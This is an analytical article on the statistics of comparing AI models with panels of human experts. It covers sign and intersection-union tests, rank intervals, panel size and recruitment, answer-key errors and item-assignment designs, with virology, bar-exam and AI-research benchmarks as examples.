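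Grading open answers adds error as well. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that when an AI model graded a test, both the choice of model and the wording of its instructions changed the results. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small. Adding questions makes confidence intervals based on such standard errors less trustworthy, because the intervals narrow while the grader's error stays the same. This could affect WCB, which uses rubrics to mark open answers, if an AI model applies them.

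Developers have often reported scores without error bars or without an expert baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how three developers reported VCT results. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline. The reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave the baseline but no labelled intervals. Readers therefore couldn't learn from any single report both how the model compared with experts and how certain its score was.

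### Testing "better than each expert tested"

The claim that a model is better than each expert tested is false if even one expert is as good as the model. To support it statistically, an evaluator has to compare the model with every expert separately, and every comparison has to be significant. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

The intersection-union test doesn't need the stricter standard usually applied when running many tests, where each test adds another chance of a false positive. If the model is no better than one particular expert, it can appear to beat every expert only by passing the test against that one, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests too can't raise that chance. If the model is no better than two of the experts and the comparisons are independent, the chance falls to at most 0.05², or 0.25%, as *Power Under Multiplicity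 Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains for experiments with several outcomes.

Drug regulators use the same reasoning. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a migraine drug that has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. No correction for multiple tests is needed, because the drug succeeds only if it relieves both. A claim that the drug helps with at least one of ten symptoms would need a correction, because ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, have a 22% chance of producing at least one. Likewise, an evaluator who claims that a model beats at least one expert has to correct for the number of experts.

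The simplest way to compare a model with a single expert is an exact sign test, which counts only the items that one got right and the other got wrong. If the two are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favour either. The chance that all of them favour the model is 1/16 (6.3%) for four items and 1/32 (3.1%) for five, so the model must win at least five for the chance to fall below 5%. If the expert won one item, the model must win seven, and if the expert won two, it must win nine.

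This test therefore can't show that an expert who answered only two items is worse than the model. Even if the expert missed both and the model got both right, the p-value would be 25%. Running the model a thousand times wouldn't change this, because the expert would still have given only two answers. If the panel includes even one such expert, the test can't establish that the model is "better than each expert tested", whatever the model's score. The evaluator can set a minimum number of answers before seeing the results, but the claim then covers only the experts who met it.

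An expert needs to answer at least five items, and most need to answer far more. Suppose the model has a 52% chance of answering each item correctly and the expert has a 22% chance, and whether one gets an item right is unrelated to whether the other does. If the expert answers ten items, the test detects the model's 30-point advantage only 19% of the time. With 36 items, the test detects it about 79% of the time.

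That would be respectable for one comparison, but the claim requires all of them to succeed. The FDA guidance warns that two independent tests with an 80% chance of success each have only a 64% chance of both succeeding. With 30 experts at 79% each, the chance that all the comparisons succeed is about 0.1%, even though the model is far better than all of them. Raising that chance to 80% would require each expert to answer roughly 90 items, or somewhat fewer if people and the model tended to find the same items hard.

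*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a proposal to make up for this lack of power by loosening the standard for each test. The FDA rejects this for drugs because it wants sound evidence for each effect separately. A looser standard would also do little for a sparse baseline. At a 7% level, four clear wins would be enough instead of five, but a comparison with the expert who gave two answers still could not reach significance.

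A test usually fails because the panel gave too few answers, so a failure doesn't show that any expert is as good as the model.

### Confidence intervals for a rank

An evaluator who can't show that a model ranks first may still be able to show that it ranks near the top. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) distinguishes observed ranks from true ranks and gives each institution a range meant to contain its true rank. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) shows how to get such ranges from confidence intervals for pairwise differences.

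Suppose an evaluator calculates an interval for the model's lead over each of 30 experts. For 12 experts the whole interval is above zero, so the model is clearly better. For the other 18 the interval includes zero. The model's true rank among the 31 is then somewhere from 1st to 19th, so its panel percentile is between the 40th and the 100th. The model may well have outscored all 30 experts in the test. The range would narrow to 1st place only if all 30 intervals were above zero.

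The range is valid only if all the intervals are right at the same time, so each must be wider than usual. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 30. Under the sign test, the model then needs ten clear wins over an expert, instead of five, to count as beating that expert.

The correction can be milder if the evaluator decides in advance how many experts the model has to beat. To test whether it is better than at least *u* of *n* experts, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the *u*th by *n* − *u* + 1. The evaluator can make the claim if the result is no more than 5%. When *u* equals *n*, the multiplier is 1 and this is the intersection-union test. For 27 of 30 experts the multiplier is 4, so the model needs seven clear wins against each of 27 experts if they win no items. The three comparisons with the weakest evidence don't count, so up to three experts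 who answered only two questions could stay on the panel without making the claim impossible.

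## From a small panel to the whole profession

Even the strictest comparison between a model and a panel of experts only covers those experts. People who hear that a model beats every virologist tested will usually want to know how many other virologists could still beat it, and how well the panel can answer that depends heavily on its size. The figures below isolate the effect of size by assuming that the experts are a random sample of their profession and that their scores are exact. In real panels, luck affects the scores and recruitment is rarely random, so they usually support weaker conclusions than these figures.

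### When nobody on the panel beats the model

Let *p* be the share of the profession who would beat the model. A randomly chosen expert fails to beat it with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* experts on a panel fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one expert in five could beat the model, a panel of ten would still contain no such person 11% of the time. The usual upper bound is the share at which this chance falls to 5%:

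(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This bound is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest panels. With 36 experts it is 8%, so in a profession of 10,000, about 800 people might be better than a model that beat the whole panel. To lower the bound to 1%, an evaluator would need to test 299 experts and find that the model beat them all.

The 8% means that if the true share were higher, a clean sweep would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the share is below 8%. Calculating a probability for the share requires a Bayesian analysis, which needs a prior. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the share exceeds *p* after a clean sweep is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), and the expected share is 1/(*n* + 2).

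| Experts, none of whom beats the model | 95% upper bound | Bayesian 95% upper bound | Bayesian average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 39% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 24% | 8% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

This prior amounts to treating the model as a randomly chosen member of the profession, which is pessimistic for a model that scores twice the experts' average. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on shares near 0% and 100%, lowers the bound to 5.2% for 36 experts and 17% for ten. The choice of prior matters more when the panel is small.

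All these formulas assume the profession is much larger than the panel. In a narrow specialty, the bound can be tighter. If only 50 people in the world work on a topic and an evaluator has tested 36 of them without finding one who beats the model, at most two of the 50 can beat it, at 95% confidence.

Testing more models on the same panel doesn't tighten the bound. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each beat every expert on VCT, but if SecureBio used the same panel each time and it happened to lack the field's best people, all three results make the models look better against the whole profession than they are.

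### Error bars for the virology percentiles

Calculating an interval for the 2025 VCT percentiles requires the panel size, which SecureBio didn't give. The rounded percentiles help narrow it down, because a small panel can produce only certain values. The published figures of 94, 89, 81, 75, 69 and 61 all match fractions of 36, and no smaller panel fits all six.

Panels of 64 or 72 would also fit these percentiles. GPT-4 Turbo's 43 fits a panel of 36 only if a tie counts as half a win, which makes 15.5 wins. AI Frontiers put o3 in the 95th percentile, which isn't possible with 36 experts, since 34 wins are 94.4% and 35 are 97.2%. With 64 experts, 61 wins would round to 95%. A panel of 36 is still a reasonable inference, and it errs on the side of wider intervals.

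The exact 95% interval for 34 wins out of 36 starts at the population share at which 34 or more wins would occur 2.5% of the time. It ends at the share at which 34 or fewer wins would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Model | Experts beaten, if the panel had 36 | Published percentile | 95% interval for the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 94 | 81% to 99% |
| o1 | 32 | 89 | 74% to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 81 | 64% to 92% |
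| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 27 | 75 | 58% to 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 25 | 69 | 52% to 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 61 | 43% to 77% |

If the panel had 64 members, o3's interval would narrow to 85% to 98%, but the conclusion would be much the same. The model was better than most virologists of the kind tested, and perhaps one in six or seven could still beat it.

In February 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro became the first model to beat the panel's median virologist, but its interval includes 50%, so the evidence that it beats the median virologist in the whole profession is not significant. The evidence first becomes significant, though barely, with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four-month difference hardly affects the wider story.

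The intervals are a poor guide to the differences between models, because all the models were compared with the same virologists. o3 outscored two more experts than o1 did. Their scores on the whole test, 43.8% and 35.4%, are a much better way to compare them because they are based on 322 questions.

By the same method, a model that beats all 36 experts has an interval of 90% to 100%. This overlaps with o3's interval because o3 beat 34 of the 36.

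These percentiles also come from the first version of the test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the July 2026 release has 279 questions instead of 322, and 172 of them need an image, down from 221. A score on the new version can't be compared directly with the old percentiles. An evaluator could recalculate the percentiles from the questions kept in the new version, but each expert would have fewer answers.

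### How good is the best of a small panel?

A model that beats every expert has beaten the panel's best, and how good that person is depends on how many people the evaluator tested. Statisticians call the highest, second-highest and other ranked values in a sample its order statistics. If ability in a profession follows a bell curve, the best member of a panel is on average this far above the profession's mean:

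| Panel size | Best member's average lead over the mean, in standard deviations | Average share of the profession above the best member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17% |
| 36 | 2.12 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.1% |

The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If one more randomly chosen expert joins a panel of *n*, each of the *n* + 1 people is equally likely to be the best, so the newcomer outscores the rest with probability 1/(*n* + 1). In a profession of 10,000, about 270 people would on average outscore the best of 36. For a particular panel, the central 95% range runs from about 7 people to about 970, depending on how good the panel's best member happened to be.

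Fewer people would outscore a model that is well ahead of the panel's best member, but neither formula uses the size of the lead. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a study of industrial maintenance, shows why ignoring it can be sensible. Nine practitioners and 29 language models answered the same 40 questions, so the design left no answers missing. The practitioners scored between 25% and 67.5%, with a mean of 45%. Seven models scored higher than the best practitioner, and the strongest reached 80%, or 32 right answers to the best practitioner's 27. None of the seven leads was statistically significant, though six models scored significantly above the human mean.

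Even if the scores were exact and the model beat all nine people on a panel, up to 28% of the profession might still beat the model. *DiagnosticIQ* accordingly limits its claim to the level of working practitioners "represented in our panel".

To use the size of the lead, an analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of human scores. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) did this with only five people, who played an adapted detective board game. After each new clue, the players answered questions about the case, and a grader marked the answers from 0 to 3. The players' overall scores were 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80. GPT-5 scored 2.10, which put it at the 98th percentile on the assumption that human scores follow a bell curve.

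They then resampled the players, the 37 questions and the model's five runs to see how much the percentile would vary.

| What varies | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (point estimate) | 98th | 53rd |
| The model's runs | 96th to 98th | 45th to 61st |
| The questions | 90th to 100th | 34th to 71st |
| The players | 93rd to 100th | 1st to 82nd |
| All three | 86th to 100th | 0th to 91st |

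The interval for GPT-4.1, a model close to the average player, covers almost the whole range. GPT-5's interval looks much narrower, but most of its precision comes from assuming a bell curve. Without that assumption, beating all five people is compatible with 45% of the population beating the model, while Leelawat and Griffin put the figure at no more than 14%. Resampling also can't add anyone more skilled than the best of the five players.

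The point estimate is also fragile, because it treats the mean and spread of five scores as the true values for everyone. If we allow for the uncertainty in both but keep the bell curve, the chance that a new player would score below GPT-5 is about 92%. That means about one person in thirteen would beat the model, rather than one in fifty.

### The best attempt out of about three

Some evaluators compare a model with the best expert from the start. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The person or model under test designs the experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or after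 120 hours of elapsed time.

The 24 experts recruited had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to the task and was paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading beforehand. The experts made 24 attempts, an average of three per task and never fewer than two. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

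The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert baseline needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. When two attempts end at different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier, averaged over attempts and tasks, was 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, and leaving that task out for everyone gave 2.25. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also beat the experts on average, with multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1.

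The models' lead in final results was smaller. On a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's final score, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, about 14% above the best expert. The "2.3 times as efficient" figure describes how fast the model reached a given score.

A baseline that takes the best attempt rises with the number of attempts. The best of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above and the best of 36 is 2.12 above. How far this would reduce the multiplier depends on how much experts differ in efficiency, so the table shows three possibilities. It assumes that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the original baseline had three attempts per task.

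| Human attempts per task | One standard deviation = 1.5 times the efficiency | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 36 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

If experts one standard deviation apart differ by a factor of two, the model's lead disappears at about 30 attempts per task. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, so a factor of two is plausible. The baseline would rise more slowly if there were a limit on how efficiently anyone can do these tasks.

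The published interval doesn't cover this effect. It was computed by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while holding each task's expert baseline fixed. Because each task had its own experts, resampling the tasks captures some of the chance variation in who attempted which task. But having only about three expert attempts per task lowers the baseline on all eight tasks, and resampling the tasks can't reveal a bias they all share.

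Other features of the design favour the experts. The baseline combines the best person's result on each of eight tasks, and a single researcher probably wouldn't match it on all of them. The comparison also uses the best human attempt but the model's average one. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an expert's cost $9,123, so for the price of one human attempt an evaluator could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn tried keeping the best of up to three attempts for some models, choosing by validation score so that the final test score didn't influence the choice.

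The 2.3 multiplier is therefore sound evidence that the model's typical attempt is more efficient than the best of about three attempts by well-qualified people, but it doesn't measure how the model compares with the best researchers in the field. The trend over time is less affected by this problem, because a stronger baseline would reduce every model's multiplier by roughly the same factor. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and they are more confident in that trend than in any one model's figure.

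### Six standard deviations by 2030

A commenter on an online forum converted the virology percentiles into z-scores, which show how many standard deviations above or below the average expert each model would be if experts' scores followed a bell curve. GPT-4 Turbo's 43rd percentile became −0.18, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 61st became 0.28 and o3's 94th became 1.55. Plotted against release dates, the six models' z-scores rose by about 0.90 a year. If the trend continued, a model would be six standard deviations above the average virologist in about 2030.

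The arithmetic is correct, and the conversion is harmless within the panel's range because it only relabels the percentiles. But the forecast depends on the far end of the scale, where the panel has no experts to define it.

The first problem is that a score six standard deviations above the experts' mean may not be possible on this test. The commenter puts o3 1.55 standard deviations above average. Its score of 43.8% is 21.7 points above the experts' mean of 22.1%, so one standard deviation is about 14 points, and six would put a model at 106%. The calculation is rough, because o3 took the whole test and the experts took tailored parts of it, but it shows that scores can't follow a bell curve that far out. Luck also widens the spread of the experts' scores, so a standard deviation on this scale doesn't measure skill alone.

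Sampling error is also larger in z-scores than it looks in percentiles. With 36 experts, o3's interval of 81% to 99% corresponds to z-scores from 0.9 to 2.5, a gap of about 21 months of progress on the trend. Beating one more virologist would have raised o3's z-score by 0.32, or four months of progress. With only six models, a single wrong date can also change the trend. The commenter placed GPT-4 Turbo in June 2023, but OpenAI announced it in November. Correcting this raises the slope to 1.14 a year and brings the forecast forward to early 2029.

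The forecast can't be tested on later models, because a model that beats every expert has no finite z-score. The trend predicts a z-score of about 2.2 for April 2026, when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and no expert beat it. That result fits the prediction, but by the 8% bound it fits any z-score above about 1.4 equally well, including some lower than the commenter gave o3 a year earlier.

A larger panel would extend the scale only slightly. The best of 10,000 virologists would on average be 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in a billion is six above it. No profession has a billion members, so "six standard deviations above the experts" isn't a level of skill that an evaluator could observe in people.

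## Who is recruited, how they are tested, and who writes the answer key

The 8% bound for a model that beats all 36 experts on a panel assumes a random sample, but in practice a panel consists of people the evaluator could find who agreed to take part. Their seniority, their working conditions and the answer key can all change a model's percentile, and recruiting more of the same kind of people doesn't correct these effects.

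### Who counts as an expert

SecureBio recruited its virologists by email and at the American Society of Virology's 43rd annual meeting. In its account of how it created the questions, SecureBio reports a minimum of one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six years, so these figures describe the question writers. It describes the baseline test-takers only as expert virologists who declared their own areas of expertise.

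The two groups probably overlap. If their averages are also similar, the typical baseline virologist was finishing a doctorate or a few years past it. Virologists at that stage may be better at troubleshooting than a professor who no longer does lab work, but they are not the leaders of their field. Self-declared expertise also adds some uncertainty, because someone who claims too many specialties will get questions outside their competence and score lower.

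The mismatch is clearest for World Class Bio, which SecureBio designed around knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the human comparison group consists of PhD-level biologists, whose mean score is below 14%. A model could outscore all of them without being compared with any of those specialists.

### The same score against a stronger group

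GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which aspiring lawyers take in many US states, shows how much the comparison group matters. OpenAI announced in 2023 that the model had scored around the 90th percentile. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* kept the reported score of 298 but compared it with a different group of test-takers.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois, mostly people who had failed in July | about 90th |
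| July test-takers in Illinois | about 68th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | about 48th in the abstract, 45th in the results |

For the last two rows, the paper assumes that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, then removes everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4's 62nd percentile among first-timers implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, which puts 30% of them below the pass mark. GPT-4 is then ahead of (62 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 46%, of those who passed, so the 45th percentile looks like the right figure.

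A similar calculation for virologists has to use invented figures, because SecureBio's announcement doesn't give scores by seniority. Suppose senior specialists make up 10% of a panel and average 42%, while the other 90% average 20%. Suppose also that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The overall average is then about 22%, which matches the virologists' actual average. A model that scores 44% beats 58% of the senior specialists and 99% of the others, which puts it at the 95th percentile of the whole panel.

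The fall would be smaller if seniority mattered less. With a senior average of 30%, the model would drop only from the 98th percentile to the 92nd. The fall also has a limit that doesn't depend on the distribution of scores. If 5% of the panel beat the model and a share *s* of the panel is senior, the model's percentile among senior members is lowest when everyone who beat it is senior. That percentile is 1 − 0.05/*s*, which is the 50th if a tenth of the panel is senior and the 90th if half is.

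A model that beats the whole panel also beats every subgroup of it, so its percentile can't fall in this way. But a tenth of a 36-person panel is about four people. Even if those four were a random sample of senior specialists, beating all of them would be compatible with 53% of senior specialists being better than the model.

### Pay, effort and dropout

Several features of a study can move the experts' scores in either direction. Whatever raises their scores lowers the model's percentile.

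| | Raises the experts' scores | Lowers the experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Who volunteers | Specialists who are confident of doing well | Junior people, if the fee is too low to attract senior ones |
| Effort | A bonus for right answers | Nothing depends on the result |
| Dropout | People who are struggling leave | Busy senior people leave |
| Questions skipped because they are hard | The evaluator ignores the blanks | The evaluator marks the blanks wrong |
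| Breaking the rules | Experts secretly use a language model | |

The clearest evidence on effort comes from schools. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) tested whether payment changed students' results on a test that didn't otherwise matter to them. According to VoxEU, students answered 25 mathematics questions from past PISA tests, which compare school systems internationally. Some received an envelope with $25 and lost $1 for each wrong answer. They learned about the money just before the test, so they could try harder but had no time to study. The payment raised scores substantially among American students but not among students in Shanghai.

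Payment raised scores most for students near the American average, according to THE Journal's *Motivation a Major Factor in U.S. Student Test Performance* (2017). It did little for those far below average, probably because they didn't know the material. The researchers estimated that greater effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking. A ranking can therefore change a lot when one side doesn't try hard, but payment helps only people who could find the answer.

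Studies of adults show smaller effects. In *ChatBench* (2025), a pilot study that paid a little for correct answers had a higher mean accuracy than an unpaid one in 19 of 27 comparisons. Chance would produce 19 or more about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they weren't, because the same people contributed to several. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus didn't raise raters' overall accuracy, though it seemed to help on harder examples (p = 0.049). Neither study tested specialists on questions in their own field.

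A rough calculation shows how much low effort could lower the virology baseline. Suppose the experts rushed a quarter of their answers and got 3% of those right, about the rate for blind guessing with five options. Their average of 22% would then imply about 28% on the rest. Using that higher figure would close a little over a quarter of the gap to o3's 43.8%. It could change o3's percentile among the experts, but the average expert would still score below o3.

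*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) found bonuses in 52 of 97 papers on human-AI decision-making, but bonuses also give participants a reason to cheat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested novices on SecureBio's tests, noted that most participants on the written tests had little incentive to use a forbidden language model because they earned an hourly wage with no reward for performance. The paper doesn't describe the experts' pay.

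Dropout can matter more than effort. Suppose 30 experts start a test and six would outscore the model, which puts it at the 80th percentile. If half of the 24 weaker experts drop out, the model beats 12 of the remaining 18 and falls to the 67th. If three of the six stronger experts drop out instead, it beats 24 of 27 and rises to the 89th. If all six drop out, the model beats every expert who finishes.

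### Time, search engines and colleagues

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on SecureBio's multiple-response tests. According to Zhang et al., the experts had not seen the question before and could use any resource except language models and their colleagues. Evaluators rarely publish this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. It found a human baseline in 49 of them and a stated time limit in only one.

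Half an hour is enough to search for a method and read part of a paper, but not to work through the research on a topic. The novices in the same study had up to an hour and a half per question on the same tests, at least three times as long as the experts, so the extra time also affects comparisons between the two groups. TasteVal's experts had hours of paid reading before they began. Virologists with a whole day per question would probably score higher than 22%, though the published results don't show by how much.

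Letting experts search the web removes part of a model's advantage. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* points out that training effectively lets a model take a closed-book exam with the book open. Some comparisons favour the experts even more. The Beam developers, for instance, gave the models no tools on SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

It is harder to decide whether experts should also be able to consult colleagues. The argument for allowing it is that virologists work that way. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls showing pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues, some with up to twenty years' experience of one technique, and describes this as the experience the test simulates. If the claim is that a model gives better advice than a laboratory already has, the model should be compared with a group of colleagues who have a search engine.

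The case for testing experts alone is that a percentile compares the model with individuals. A team's score depends on who joins and how members settle disagreements, and it can't show how many virologists the model would outscore. Some people who ask a model for help also have no experienced colleagues nearby, so their realistic alternative is one adviser with half an hour to spare.

When experts are tested working alone with web access, the results can support a claim that a model outscores individual experts at quick consultations, but not that it outperforms a laboratory.

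The ban on language models is easier to justify, because without it the baseline would partly measure the models. It also made little difference to the first virologists. SecureBio asked some of them whether they used language models in their work, and all said no. For a panel recruited today, the ban might remove a tool that many members use every day.

### Which questions stay in the test

Removing the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web makes sense for a test of rare knowledge, but it also removes many that experts would get right. Suppose SecureBio had started with exactly 500 questions, the filter had removed 178, and experts and a model would each have got 80% of the removed questions right. On the remaining 322, the experts score 22% and the model 44%. On all 500, they would have scored 43% and 57%. The model leads either way, but the filter widens its lead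 from 14 points to 22 and makes its score twice the experts' instead of a third higher.

The filter may also favour models. A question stays in the test if a person can't find the answer by searching, sometimes because the relevant facts are scattered across many documents. SecureBio suggests that language models are good at combining scattered facts from papers, forums and patents. Web access probably also helps the experts less than it would on an unfiltered test.

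Other test makers drop questions that too many models answer correctly. At the workshop behind *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a question qualified only if at most three of five models got it right. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. A filter like this selects questions that are unusually hard for those models, including some they got wrong by chance. On the resulting test, the same models would look weaker compared with experts than they would on similar unfiltered questions.

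### Disagreeing with the key

Each question in the virology test has four to ten statements, and a test-taker who disagrees on even one of them with the few virologists behind the answer gets the whole question wrong. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one independently, a score of 22% means agreeing with the answer key on about 74% of statements, and a score of 44% means agreeing on about 85%. Experts and models are much closer on single statements than their scores suggest.

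An expert can lose marks this way without being wrong, because laboratories have different habits and a step that the question's reviewers considered unnecessary may be essential with another group's cells. An expert who made no mistakes but had good reasons to disagree with the answer key on one statement in twenty would score only 77% on five-statement questions. A model trained on the writing of thousands of scientists may be better at predicting the majority view. SecureBio itself interprets the models' success as a "wisdom of the crowd" effect.

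The test can't distinguish a model that understands an experiment better than the expert from one that is better at guessing what other virologists would say, though the second skill is also useful because the majority is often right. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench largely avoids this ambiguity by taking its answers from known properties of the data. That is harder for advice on laboratory technique, where someone would have to run the experiment.

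SecureBio also found a few cases in which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the experts' key. Either the models are making the same mistake or the key is wrong, and asking the same experts again may not show which is true.

### What wrong keys do to a percentile

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key. A test-taker's expected score is

(1 − *e*) × (accuracy on questions with a correct key) + *e* × (share of wrong keys that their answers match).

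If nobody's answers match the errors in the answer key, those errors lower every expected score by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when one group matches the errors more often. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of questions, and an expert gets 50% of the other questions right while a model gets 48%. If the model matches 30% of the wrong answers in the key and the expert matches 5%, the model scores 46.2% and the expert 45.5%, so the model ranks higher only because it repeats more of the key's errors. If the question writers' mistakes are more common among virologists than in models' training data, the errors favour the experts instead.

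Wrong answer keys distort the scores of experts who answered few questions the most. If 10% of keys are wrong, an expert who answers two questions has a 19% chance of getting at least one question with a wrong key, and each wrong key can change the expert's score by 50 points. For someone who answers 36 questions, a single wrong key changes the score by less than three points. Correcting one key could therefore reverse a matched comparison between a model and an expert who answered only a few questions, and so create or overturn a claim that the model beat every expert.

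Wrong answer keys seem to have little effect on how models rank against each other. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how other models had answered, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key it had flagged. Removing the 125 questions whose keys both rejected raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and left their order unchanged, apart from one pair that had been tied. This is less reassuring for expert baselines, because models often choose the same answers. A wrong key therefore tends to lower all their scores by the same amount, but it may lower an expert's score by more or less. In 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer, and the audit rejected the key in 59 of them. Such agreement is an easy way to find suspicious keys, though a human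 specialist should check them, because an AI auditor may share the models' mistakes.

An audit can introduce bias if it examines only the questions a model got wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of six benchmarks by physicists. On four of them, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. In one of these four, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, the audit reduced 202 questions to 116 and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model had about 96 right answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the rise came entirely from removing questions.

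The removed questions were faulty, and the model is clearly better at physics than its first score suggested. But the physicists had no reason to look for questions on which the model had matched a wrong key. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks, acknowledges the same gap for questions that all its selected models answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, five of them by matching a wrong key, and ten of its 50 misses are due to wrong keys. Removing only the ten faulty misses raises its score to 50/90, or 56%. Removing all 15 faulty questions raises it to 45/85, or 53%.

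To report a percentile, the evaluator also has to rescore the experts' answers with every correction. This gets harder when a test changes in other ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that OpenAI's o3 report and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report both used an early variant of the virology test with slightly different questions. The July 2026 version is shorter overall but has 107 questions without images instead of 101, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as removing others. The original virologists never answered the new questions, so those questions can't count in a comparison with them unless SecureBio tested experts again.

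## Designing and reporting a baseline that supports the claim

Many problems with sparse baselines are easier to prevent than to correct. The main way to prevent them is to decide in advance who answers which items. Suppose 40 virologists can each spend ten hours on a test. At half an hour per item, each answers 20 items, for a total of 400 hours and 800 answers. At $200 an hour, the rate in an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the answers would cost $80,000.

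### Three ways to assign the items

Suppose the test has 50 items, 25 in each of two fields, and 20 of the experts specialise in each field. The evaluator could assign the items in at least three ways:

- **Tailored.** Each expert answers 20 of the 25 items in their own field.
- **Anchor items plus tailored items.** Everyone answers the same ten anchor items, five from each field, and then ten of the remaining 20 items in their own field.
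- **Balanced incomplete block design.** The evaluator divides the test into five blocks of ten items, A to E, with five items from each field in every block. The blocks form ten pairs, and each pair makes up one booklet. Four experts, two from each field, receive each booklet at random.

The ten booklets are AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, BD, CE, DA and EB. This layout comes from *Example of a BIB Design*, published by NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. *Booklet Designs in Large-Scale Assessments of Student Achievement* (Frey, Hartig and Rupp, 2009) gives four conditions that a balanced incomplete block design has to meet: no block appears twice in a booklet, every block appears equally often overall, all booklets are the same length, and every pair of blocks appears together equally often.

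The NCES layout also puts each block first in two booklets and second in two, because people do worse as they tire. In the 2003 round of PISA, the international school survey, items were about half a logit easier at the start of a booklet than at the end. Frey and colleagues estimate that this equals about 10% more correct answers. Fatigue could matter at least as much in ten hours of hard virology. Using every possible order isn't practical, since the 13 blocks and four positions of PISA 2006 would have required 17,160 booklets.

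To compare the three assignments, suppose an expert gets 30% of the items right in their own field and 14% in the other, for an average of 22%.

| | Tailored | Anchor plus tailored | Balanced blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per expert in own field / other field | 20 / 0 | 15 / 5 | 10 / 10 |
| Answers per item | 16 | 40 for anchor items, 10 for the rest | 16 |
| Standard error of one expert's score in their own field | 10 points | 12 points | 14 points |
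| Standard error of one expert's score on the whole test | no estimate | 10 points | 9 points |
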